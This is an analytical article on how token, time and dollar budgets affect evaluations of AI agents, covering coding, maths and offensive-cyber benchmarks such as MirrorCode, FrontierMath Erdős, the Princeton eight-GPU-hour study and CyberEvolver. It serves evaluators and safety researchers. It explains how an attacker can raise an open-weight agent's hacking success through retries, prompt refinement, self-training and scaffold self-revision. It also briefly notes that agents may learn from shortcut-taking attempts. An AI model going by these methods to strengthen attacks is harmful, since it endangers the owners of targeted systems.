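MirrorCode, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed with METR, lets an agent check its work thoroughly. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the task as rebuilding an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original as often as it likes, read its documentation and look at example tests, but has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that an agent cannot pass by storing a table of answers. The agent can run the visible tests at any time without ending the attempt. On long runs, the scaffold uses compaction.

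One of the 25 target programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to produce what Epoch regards as a near-complete rebuild. The best attempts at gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. If Opus 4.7 spent its $251 at an even rate, a $10 cap would have stopped it after about 34 minutes. A MirrorCode program counts as solved only if it passes every test, so the unfinished version would have scored zero.

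In the main experiments, attempts had no time limit and, except on the largest programs, a budget of 1 billion tokens each, 125 times the larger of METR's two token caps from a year earlier. Epoch had used a tighter limit in an April 2026 preview. According to a summary of the findings in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026), agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they ran out of tokens, and the developers thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly have finished the hardest one, a programming language called Pkl, with more tokens.

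The benchmark remains hard even with larger budgets. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model fully rebuilt any of the large programs, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. At that level of spending, a lack of budget is a less convincing explanation for failure, but it remains possible if the agent is still getting more tests to pass when it stops.

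The target programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Epoch screened for signs of memorisation and found that models solved some programs without such signs and failed on some with them. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed. A model that has partly memorised a program would need fewer tokens to rebuild it, so the $251 for gotree may understate the cost of rebuilding an unfamiliar program.

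### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems at $300 each

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, drawn from the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, picked some of the hardest and most interesting. The agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language Lean. An accepted proof is almost certainly correct, so repeated attempts are unlikely to accumulate false successes.

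Each model made one attempt at each conjecture and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Even this small score depended on the prices used to calculate spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts recorded as stopping at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. In the same run, Astra had also disproved problem 1, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result because it exceeded the $300 cap, but at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices it would have counted and the score would have been three. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could see its remaining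 budget. When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left, and it may have paced itself accordingly.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or changes to the agent. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these attempts were unsystematic and do not count as a benchmark score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

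Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost of every successful attempt, which makes it possible to count how many would have fitted under other caps.

| Problem | Completed attempts | Solved within $100 | Within $200 | Within $300 | Within $700 | Within $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
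| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Astra would have appeared unable to solve problem 126 with a cap of $100 per attempt, but certain to solve it with a cap of $300. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so a $300 cap would have stopped all of the benchmark's successful attempts at those problems before they finished. Other attempts might have succeeded under the cap, since the cost of a solution can vary widely; for problem 74, it ranged from $47 to $271. The counts also assume that an agent told it had only $100 would have worked in the same way.

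Retries also mattered. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in one of three attempts, so a single attempt at each, even with a generous budget, would probably have left at least one unsolved. Attempt length and the number of attempts changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The additional solutions were expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of a solution in the benchmark run at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3%. Across all attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 per conjecture solved. That figure includes the cost of solving the same two easier problems repeatedly and of 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. It is unclear how much can be inferred from those failures, because there were only about three per conjecture, and an agent with a 63% chance of success on each attempt would fail three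 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Meeting the Lean requirement also uses part of the budget. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because it had to formalise a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while formalising it.

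*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 solutions cannot extend Astra's curve because they include work by other systems, and possibly by people, without standardised budgets. But they show that failure to solve a problem at $300 was poor evidence that it was out of reach.

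### What a limit in hours or dollars measures

Under a time limit, how much a slow server holds an agent back depends on how long its commands take. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step and then runs a command. Ignoring the time it takes to read the record, it can complete this many steps in eight hours:

| Speed of the model | Command takes 10 seconds | Command takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
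| 50 tokens per second | 960 | 90 |
| 200 tokens per second | 1,920 | 94 |

If an agent's commands run quickly, serving the model four times as fast doubles the number of steps the agent can take within a time cap. Faster serving makes almost no difference when the commands are slow, such as training a small model in a machine-learning task. Running those commands on a faster machine would help far more.

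On MirrorCode, serving speed could determine whether an attempt finishes. The public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so the time limit would have cut off the 19-day run. If nearly all of those 19 days were spent waiting for the model's output, serving the model three times as fast would have cut the run to a little over six days.

METR's data on open-weight models suggest that the differences can be large. METR lists 3.7 times as much working time for Qwen2.5-72B as for Qwen2-72B, although the models are the same size and had the same token cap. The extra time may come from Qwen2.5-72B's unreliable host, from longer work on the tasks, or from both, and the totals do not separate the two. Models that reason at length before answering also take longer. Stanford HAI describes o1, one such model, as 30 times slower than GPT-4o, so it can take far fewer actions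 in the same number of hours.

People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can change most of this. They can serve one agent at a time instead of sharing the machine with other customers, buy faster chips, or run several copies of the target so that tests finish sooner. METR's 16-hour result for DeepSeek-V3 consisted of 32 half-hour runs, which a user with enough hardware could run all at once and finish in half an hour. A user with slow hardware can let the model run for a month. An evaluator's time limit therefore reflects a real constraint only when the user has limited time to act on the target, for instance because its owner will notice the intrusion or fix the flaw. Otherwise it is better to cap tokens and also report the hours.

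A money cap reflects a limit that users actually face, but a time cap can end an attempt before the money is spent. The Erdős benchmark caps each attempt at $300 and 72 hours, so an agent has to spend more than about $4.17 an hour to reach the money cap first. Astra spent about $15 an hour in its two successful attempts, a rate at which $300 would last about 20 hours. A cheap open-weight model that spent $1 an hour would stop after 72 hours with $228 unspent, and a table of scores would list its $72 attempt beside Astra's $300 one as though the budgets were equal.

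Costs also differ between models from the same developer. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. A newer model can therefore do less or more work than its predecessor under the same spending cap.

A money cap can be based on what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the cost of the agents' tokens in METR's data and divided it by the human cost of each task. At the task length where a model succeeds half the time, this ratio has not been rising as models improve. A cap set at a fixed fraction of human cost would grow with the task, unlike a flat $10 cap. For gotree, even two weeks of an engineer's time at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $4,000, about sixteen times the amount spent running Opus 4.7. But an attacker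 may spend more than the human labour would cost if the target is valuable or if nobody with the right skills would take the job.

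## An attacker with eight GPU-hours: the Princeton study of an open-weight agent

The time and money caps discussed so far applied to a finished agent. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also spend part of the budget on improving the agent before using it. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, fixed the total budget and compared several ways of spending it. Their attacker has eight GPU-hours, which means eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, or two hours on four. That costs less than $36 at Amazon's rental prices.

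With eight GPU-hours, Wei and colleagues raised the agent's success rate on a set of easy hacking challenges from 0.58 by more than 40%, which puts it at 0.81 or higher. In the study, presented at NeurIPS 2025, they argued that evaluators should measure how far an attacker could improve an agent as well as how the unmodified agent performs. Their data support this, although most of the 40% gain comes from comparing one attempt with many.

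### The agent, the tasks and the rules

The agent consisted of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, and a scaffold that other researchers had published with the NYU CTF benchmark. The tasks came from three suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string. InterCode CTF draws on a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 challenges from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions.

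The main result comes from InterCode CTF alone. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of its 100 tasks as unsolvable, mostly because the agent had to connect to a server that no longer existed. They split the rest into 54 development tasks that the attacker may practise on and 36 test tasks with a similar mix of difficulty. With 20 rounds per attempt, the unmodified agent had an average pass@1 of 0.58 on the test tasks.

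The attacker cannot use a stronger model, expert advice or any information the agent does not obtain from its environment. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because outside help would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the model. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei also gives a legal reason for measuring improvement against cost. American negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and a modification that costs $36 is easier to foresee than one that needs a research laboratory.

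### Five ways to spend the budget

The study distinguishes compute used on the task at hand from compute used beforehand to improve the agent, since those improvements can carry over to other tasks.

An attacker can use compute at deployment for more attempts, more rounds per attempt, or prompt refinement. In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its failed attempt and adds a few lines of advice to the task description before trying again. The other two methods, self-training and workflow refinement, take place before deployment and require the development tasks. Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls each round, and each new version is scored on the development tasks.

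| Method | When the computing is spent | What eight GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During use | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds | During use | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | During use | Up to 15 attempts, with a revision after each failure |
| Self-training | Before use | The training, then up to 3 further attempts |
| Workflow refinement | Before use | The search, then up to 3 further attempts |

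These figures appear to cover the whole test set. Wei and colleagues list 1.12 GPU-hours for evaluating the self-trained agent on it. The agent can fit 33 attempts at all 36 tasks into eight hours only because it skips tasks it has already solved. The budget therefore comes to about a dollar per task. It doesn't include the cost of finding a working method, such as failed training runs or the researchers' time.

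Going from 20 to 50 rounds makes each attempt two and a half times as long but cuts the number of attempts by a factor of more than six, from 33 to 5. The drop is this steep partly because the first pass through the test set uses the most compute, since no task has dropped out yet, and with only 5 attempts that pass makes up a much larger share of the total. The model also has to process a longer record in the later rounds.

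Longer attempts helped this agent little. Its pass@1 stopped rising at 40 rounds, and in one example with a limit of 60 rounds, it gave nearly the same response from the fifth round to the last. When the limit on the NYU suite was raised from 10 to 30 rounds, the agent ran out of rounds on 73 tasks, down from 131. But it failed 61 tasks because the scaffold could not parse its output, up from 14, and overflowed the context window on 32, up from 13. The average number of tasks it solved rose only from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200.

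### Retrying with and without revision

Prompt refinement gave the best result within the eight GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from independent attempts does not fully capture the threat. They are right in principle, because a user who learns from failures can do better than independent attempts, so pass@k is not an upper bound on that user's success rate.

The size of the advantage is another matter. An appendix counts the tasks that remained unsolved after each number of attempts, from which the success rates follow:

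| Attempts | Solved with plain retries | Solved with prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 81.4% |

After ten attempts, the two methods differ by about a third of one task. They are identical on the first attempt, because there is no failure to learn from yet, so the three-point gap in the first row is due to chance, and it is larger than any later gap. Refinement did overtake plain retries after a worse start, which counts in its favour, but a lead this small on 36 tasks could easily disappear on another set.

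Refinement also takes more GPU time per attempt, so the budget covers 15 refined attempts or 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues note that refinement nearly eliminated failures from badly formatted output, cutting them from 2.9 tasks to 0.2. But plain retries cut them from 2.4 to 0.1, so the agent did not need advice to get past these errors.

Ten plain attempts already reach 80.6%, or 39% above the baseline. The headline gain is therefore mainly a warning to evaluators who run each task once. This experiment adds a few points at most for evaluators who already report pass@10 or pass@30 on resettable tasks.

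### Targets that allow only one attempt

Attackers get the full benefit of retries only on tasks that can be reset, including those where they have many identical copies of the target. On one-shot targets, only pass@1 matters, and extra rounds are also less useful because the agent can't undo a bad move. Wei and colleagues call such targets "stateful", meaning that they retain the effects of the agent's actions. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, uses the word differently: a stateful attack is a conversation in which the model under attack still has the earlier turns.

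An attacker with a single attempt has to make most improvements beforehand. Two rounds of workflow refinement reduced the average number of failed test tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, which raises pass@1 from 55% to 63%. After nine rounds, the average was 13.4 failed tasks. The eight-point gain is useful, but far smaller than the 22 points that ten plain attempts added on resettable tasks.

The evidence for self-training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful attempts at the development tasks. They report that after five passes through this data, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every k they tried. But their count of failed tasks did not improve, going from 16.2 before training to 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. Ten passes also doubled the number of failures in which the agent kept repeating itself. The ten-pass version did better on single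 attempts at the development tasks but worse at larger k, because its attempts had become more alike. Ten passes might therefore suit an attacker who gets only one attempt at a target, but would hurt one who can retry.

The fixed budget also disadvantages methods that need preparation. Collecting the training examples and fine-tuning the model took about six of the eight GPU-hours, leaving only about two for using the model. But an attacker pays for this preparation, roughly $27, only once. Over a thousand targets, that is under three cents each, whereas retries cost money on every target. A budget per target and a budget for a whole campaign can therefore favour different methods.

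Preparation also has to carry over to the real target. In this study, the practice and test tasks came from the same competition, and Wei and colleagues matched them for difficulty. They assume that an attacker could study a target and build a development set that imitates it, but they did not test how closely the set would have to resemble the target.

Two later studies suggest that preparation can work across less similar tasks, though both break the rule against outside help. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on other models' successful attempts at a separate collection of challenges, then tested them on the same three suites. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), training on 486 such attempts produced gains of up to 11.6 percentage points. The same paper points out that this kind of training includes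 any attempt that captured the flag, so the model may also learn from attempts that used a shortcut. This weakness applies equally to the self-training by Wei and colleagues.

In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 200 practice tasks to improve a model's written instructions, leaving the model itself unchanged. The method draws on descriptions of the practice flaws and on their fixes. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 38% to 55% and GPT-5.4 from 49% to 67.5%. Neither model is open-weight, but instructions developed with GPT-5.4 also raised the smaller model to 65%. A real attacker might similarly prepare instructions with a strong commercial model and use them with a downloaded one, although the Princeton study doesn't allow its attacker to do this.

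Training does not always help. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss, found no significant improvement from further training on cyber tasks. It attributes this to the model's extensive earlier training as a general agent, and most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses rather than gaps in security knowledge.

A good pass@1 on a static challenge also doesn't guarantee success against a target that reacts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on two simulated networks, with and without another AI agent defending them. The attacker took over the enterprise network in about four hours without a defender and in about twelve when Opus 4.6 also ran the defence. On the military network, it succeeded after about 48 hours without a defender but compromised no machines with one. However, the defended runs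 lasted less than seven hours, so they don't show whether the defence would have held for 48.

### Easy tasks, an old model and a weak scaffold

InterCode CTF was well suited to showing gains from repeated attempts because the agent could already solve more than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and many of the rest were within reach. On the harder suites, it solved an average of 6.5 of the 200 NYU challenges and 2.6 of the 40 Cybench challenges with 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues report that more attempts also helped on these suites, with diminishing returns, but the 40% figure does not apply to them.

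Relative gains can also mislead when the starting point is low. The increase from 5.1 to 6.8 solved NYU tasks is a relative gain of a third but an absolute gain of less than one percentage point. Evaluators comparing suites should report both figures.

The test set has 36 tasks, so each one is worth almost three percentage points. The study's confidence intervals measure how much results vary when the agent repeats the same tasks, but not how much they would vary with different tasks. The intervals are therefore of little use for estimating how large the gain would be on another suite.

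The model and scaffold were also weak. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the scaffold could not shorten a record that outgrew the context window. Another scaffold, described in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), solved 18 of the 200 NYU challenges, compared with 8 for the baseline published with that suite. If the starting scaffold is poor, part of any later gain comes from repairing faults that a careful evaluator would have fixed before the test. This makes the study a weaker measure of how much attackers can add to a well-prepared evaluation. It also means that an evaluation with a poor scaffold could badly underestimate a model.

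### Newer models and harder tasks

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, studied a similar question with newer models and harder tasks. They used four large open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Besides NYU CTF, the tasks included 33 simulated break-ins from AutoPenBench and 40 real software flaws from CVE-Bench, which the agent had to exploit with or without a description.

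CyberEvolver carries revision much further than the Princeton study. After each failed attempt, the model diagnoses what went wrong and edits several parts of the scaffold, including its instructions, its notes on techniques and the way it processes the output of commands. It keeps several variants of the agent and continues from the most promising ones, up to 16 attempts per target. Fan and colleagues compared this with 16 independent attempts by the unmodified agent. Averaged over the four models, the solve rates were:

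| Tasks | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19.3% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 14.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 18.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

CyberEvolver's solve rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than pass@16, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens. It was ahead with every model on every set of tasks. Compared with the Princeton result, this is much stronger evidence that independent attempts do not give an upper bound.

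How the agent revises itself affects its success rate. Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, close to the prompt refinement of Wei and colleagues, in which Kimi-K2.5 updated a written playbook after each of 16 attempts at a target. With the playbook, the agent solved 43.2% of the NYU challenges, compared with 39.6% for plain retries, but only 54.5% of AutoPenBench, compared with 60.6%. Bad advice in the playbook can spoil later attempts that would have succeeded from a fresh start.

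Some of CyberEvolver's gain may again come from a poor starting point. The unmodified agent was deliberately minimal, and the largest improvement, from 24.3% to 63.6%, was for Qwen3-235B on AutoPenBench. But two scaffolds that people had designed for such tasks scored at most 27.3% with the same model, although they had only four attempts. The faults were evidently not obvious enough for those designers to avoid.

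Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. This is a sensible minimum, and it would have exposed the gap between 58% and 81% on InterCode CTF. But on three of the four sets of tasks in the table, going from 4 to 16 attempts added one percentage point or less, so an evaluator following the advice could have stopped there, well below what the same model achieved with a revised scaffold.

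A high limit on rounds also doesn't show whether the agent would score higher if it used its budget differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the agent could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, but still predicts that a stronger scaffold would raise the scores. To test a different use of the budget, an evaluator has to let the agent revise its approach between attempts and plot the resulting curve as well. Fan and colleagues did this, and their curve was still rising in the later generations, but they stopped at 16 attempts per target.

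## Raising the cap on cyber tasks: the tests by AISI and Irregular

The agent in the Princeton study stopped improving after 40 rounds per attempt. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reported that newer models keep improving for much longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks under an unusually high cap of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They tested models released before and during November 2025, and both used compaction or a similar method.

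Budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow improved the results of newer models and, to a lesser extent, older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, the number that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, that would be about six tasks that models would have seemed unable to solve under the 10-million-token cap.

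The long runs were fairly cheap. At AISI, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repetition makes the evaluations expensive. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at all 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model, whereas an attacker interested in one target would pay only for attempts at that target.

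The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check them for faults. AISI says the samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to give precise rates. The tests also cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But old and new models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each task. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, although the test for this was lenient. A model counted as still improving if, over the last doubling of the budget, its success rate rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough.

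The comparison between generations is more convincing. The rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. This may not hold for all kinds of work, since MIRI found no consistent trend over time in the rate of gain per token, although the largest budget that models could use did grow.

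### Growth with the logarithm of tokens

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. To show what is at stake, it gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is 4.64 doublings, so the 25 extra points come to about 5.4 per doubling:

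success rate in % ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

The formula gives a success rate of 35% at 100 million tokens and 41% at 200 million. Each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 points. The formula stops making sense when extended much further. It gives a success rate slightly below zero at 1 million tokens and reaches 100% at about 400 billion, even if some of the tasks are impossible.

Even between 2 and 50 million tokens, the slope depends on the suite as well as the model. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the smooth average through the individual tasks behind it. Successful runs at the same task need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore climbs from near zero to its final level over a fairly narrow range of budgets. (With independent restarts, raising the chance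 of success on a hard task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts.)

Success rates on different tasks climb at different token budgets. If these budgets are spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the cap brings in the same number of tasks, and the average success rate rises in equal steps. If the suite contains many tasks that need 10 to 50 million tokens and none that need more, the average will rise steeply over that range and then level off. A slope measured on one suite is therefore a poor guide to the slope on another, or at budgets beyond the largest one tested.

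There is some direct evidence that growth slows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten comparisons for every one lost. Independent sampling gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than that. A straight line fitted to their results at moderate budgets would have overestimated their performance at larger ones. However, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports logarithmic growth with no plateau on two simulated networks.

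Slow growth is also easy to miss. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments, found that doubling the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens gave one model almost no improvement on Cybench, even though the model regularly ran out of tokens. A gain of 5.4 points on Cybench's 40 tasks is only about two tasks, which random variation could hide, so the result is weak evidence against the findings at 50 million tokens.

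Evaluators would need much less compute if they could predict performance at high budgets from short runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation took five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But new models also solve new tasks, and these were hard to predict. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor without showing what it can now do, which evaluators need to know when assessing dangerous capabilities.

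### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't reflect how much each attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, proposes also reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. METR notes that Erol and colleagues had defined nearly the same measure earlier that year, as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success.

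Irregular gives two examples from a leading model. On a challenge about a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at $40.18 per attempt and $965 per success. Many attackers could therefore afford a success on some tasks where the model usually fails.

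These are averages, so some attackers would pay much more. Someone who spends $224 on the first challenge has about a 64% chance of at least one success, and would have to spend about $670 for a 95% chance. The second average may also be very uncertain. The 4.16% success rate could come from one success in 24 attempts, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the cost would run from about $190 to $38,000.

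As the token cap increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises. Under a very low cap, nearly every attempt runs out of tokens before it can succeed, so the money spent produces almost no successes. A higher cap lets more attempts finish. Beyond some point, the extra tokens mostly go to attempts in which the model has made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the task. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on subsets of difficult challenges.

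AISI's hypothetical model shows the same shape. Suppose that its success rate follows the formula and each attempt stops as soon as it succeeds:

| Cap per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1.0% | 116 million |
| 2 million | 5.0% | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 129 million |

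The average number of tokens used per success is lowest with a cap near 3 million tokens. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million uses about 240 million tokens for each additional success, which raises the average.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point of this curve to get the most from a capability estimate without overspending. This works for estimating the cost of a success, but it conflicts with AISI's own warning about low budgets. In the table, an evaluator who stopped at the cap where the curve is lowest would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30%.

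The minimum is most useful to an attacker with many interchangeable targets, who should abandon an attempt at about that point and move on to the next target. It doesn't show which tasks are possible. A task that takes 30 million tokens has no successes under a 3-million-token cap, and an average over the suite hides this because easier tasks still succeed. An evaluator concerned with worst cases has to test well beyond the minimum and examine each task separately, since an attacker may want one particular target and be willing to pay for it.

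A high cap can also mislead, by making an attack look too expensive. On Irregular's harder challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average because they stopped at the goal, while failed attempts cost about $42. If every successful attempt cost $10 or less, an attacker who stopped each attempt at $10 would pay at most $240 per success instead of $965. Evaluators can avoid both errors by showing the cost at each cap on the capability curve.

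Irregular limits the measure to attackers who can try many targets, or retry one, without serious consequences. It also recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on a task that no attempt solved. Failure after spending $10,000 is much better evidence that an agent can't solve a task than failure after spending $2.

### Tokens and human working time

AISI's analysis of July 2026 puts numbers on the link between human working time and the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models, and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, attempted by 11. In both sets, the number of tokens grows as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0:

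tokens ≈ c × (human time)^a

Here c is a constant and a is the exponent. If a is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and if a is 0.7, it needs five times as many.

AISI's rough rule of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's overstates this growth if taken literally. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and the exponent is between 0.7 and 1, a 40-hour task would take about 26 to 80 million tokens, not billions. The rule is therefore too imprecise to use for setting a cap.

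The fit also uses only successful runs, and for each task it takes the one that used the fewest tokens. A run cannot succeed after its budget has run out, so the most demanding tasks are either missing or represented by successes that used unusually few tokens. This makes the exponent look smaller than it is. Short tasks bias it in the other direction, because agents solve them more often and the minimum of many successes tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. This exaggerates the difference between short and long tasks. It is unclear which bias is larger. A cap based on the fit would also be too low for most attempts, since they need more tokens than the minimum.

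Some long tasks need few tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results on six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six. These runs used at most about 300,000 tokens for each hour a human expert would need. The number of tokens needed also falls as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues studied ten models, and their fitted trend implies that, on the 27 cyber tasks all ten could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest.

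Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of this growth comes from larger tasks needing more work, as they do for people, rather than from "inference scaling". If the cost stays at a constant fraction of the human cost as tasks grow, the model is simply doing more work. Inference scaling instead means spending ever more tokens on a task of a given size, with diminishing returns. A benchmark's capability curve mixes the two. The distinction matters for forecasting, but an evaluator using a low cap would miss the successes in either case.

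### The time horizon at different budgets

Agents are more likely to run out of tokens on long tasks, so the measured time horizon depends on the cap. AISI calculated 80% time horizons for the models it tested at several token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable current models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

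That sevenfold rise came from a twentyfold increase in the cap, so each doubling of the cap lengthened the horizon by about 57%. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict at least a twentyfold rise. Many failures on long tasks must therefore have other causes, unless the suite cannot measure the full gain.

AISI's task suite may well be unable to measure a horizon of 14 hours. In May, its longest task took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI had kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and said that without the cap, success rates were so high that horizons could not be calculated. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which can still give a finite answer in such cases, but the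 answer then depends partly on the penalty. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI measured them for just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the figure of 14 hours. The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the 80% horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a low cap understates their ability more than that of older models. On roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, newer models still did worse than older ones.

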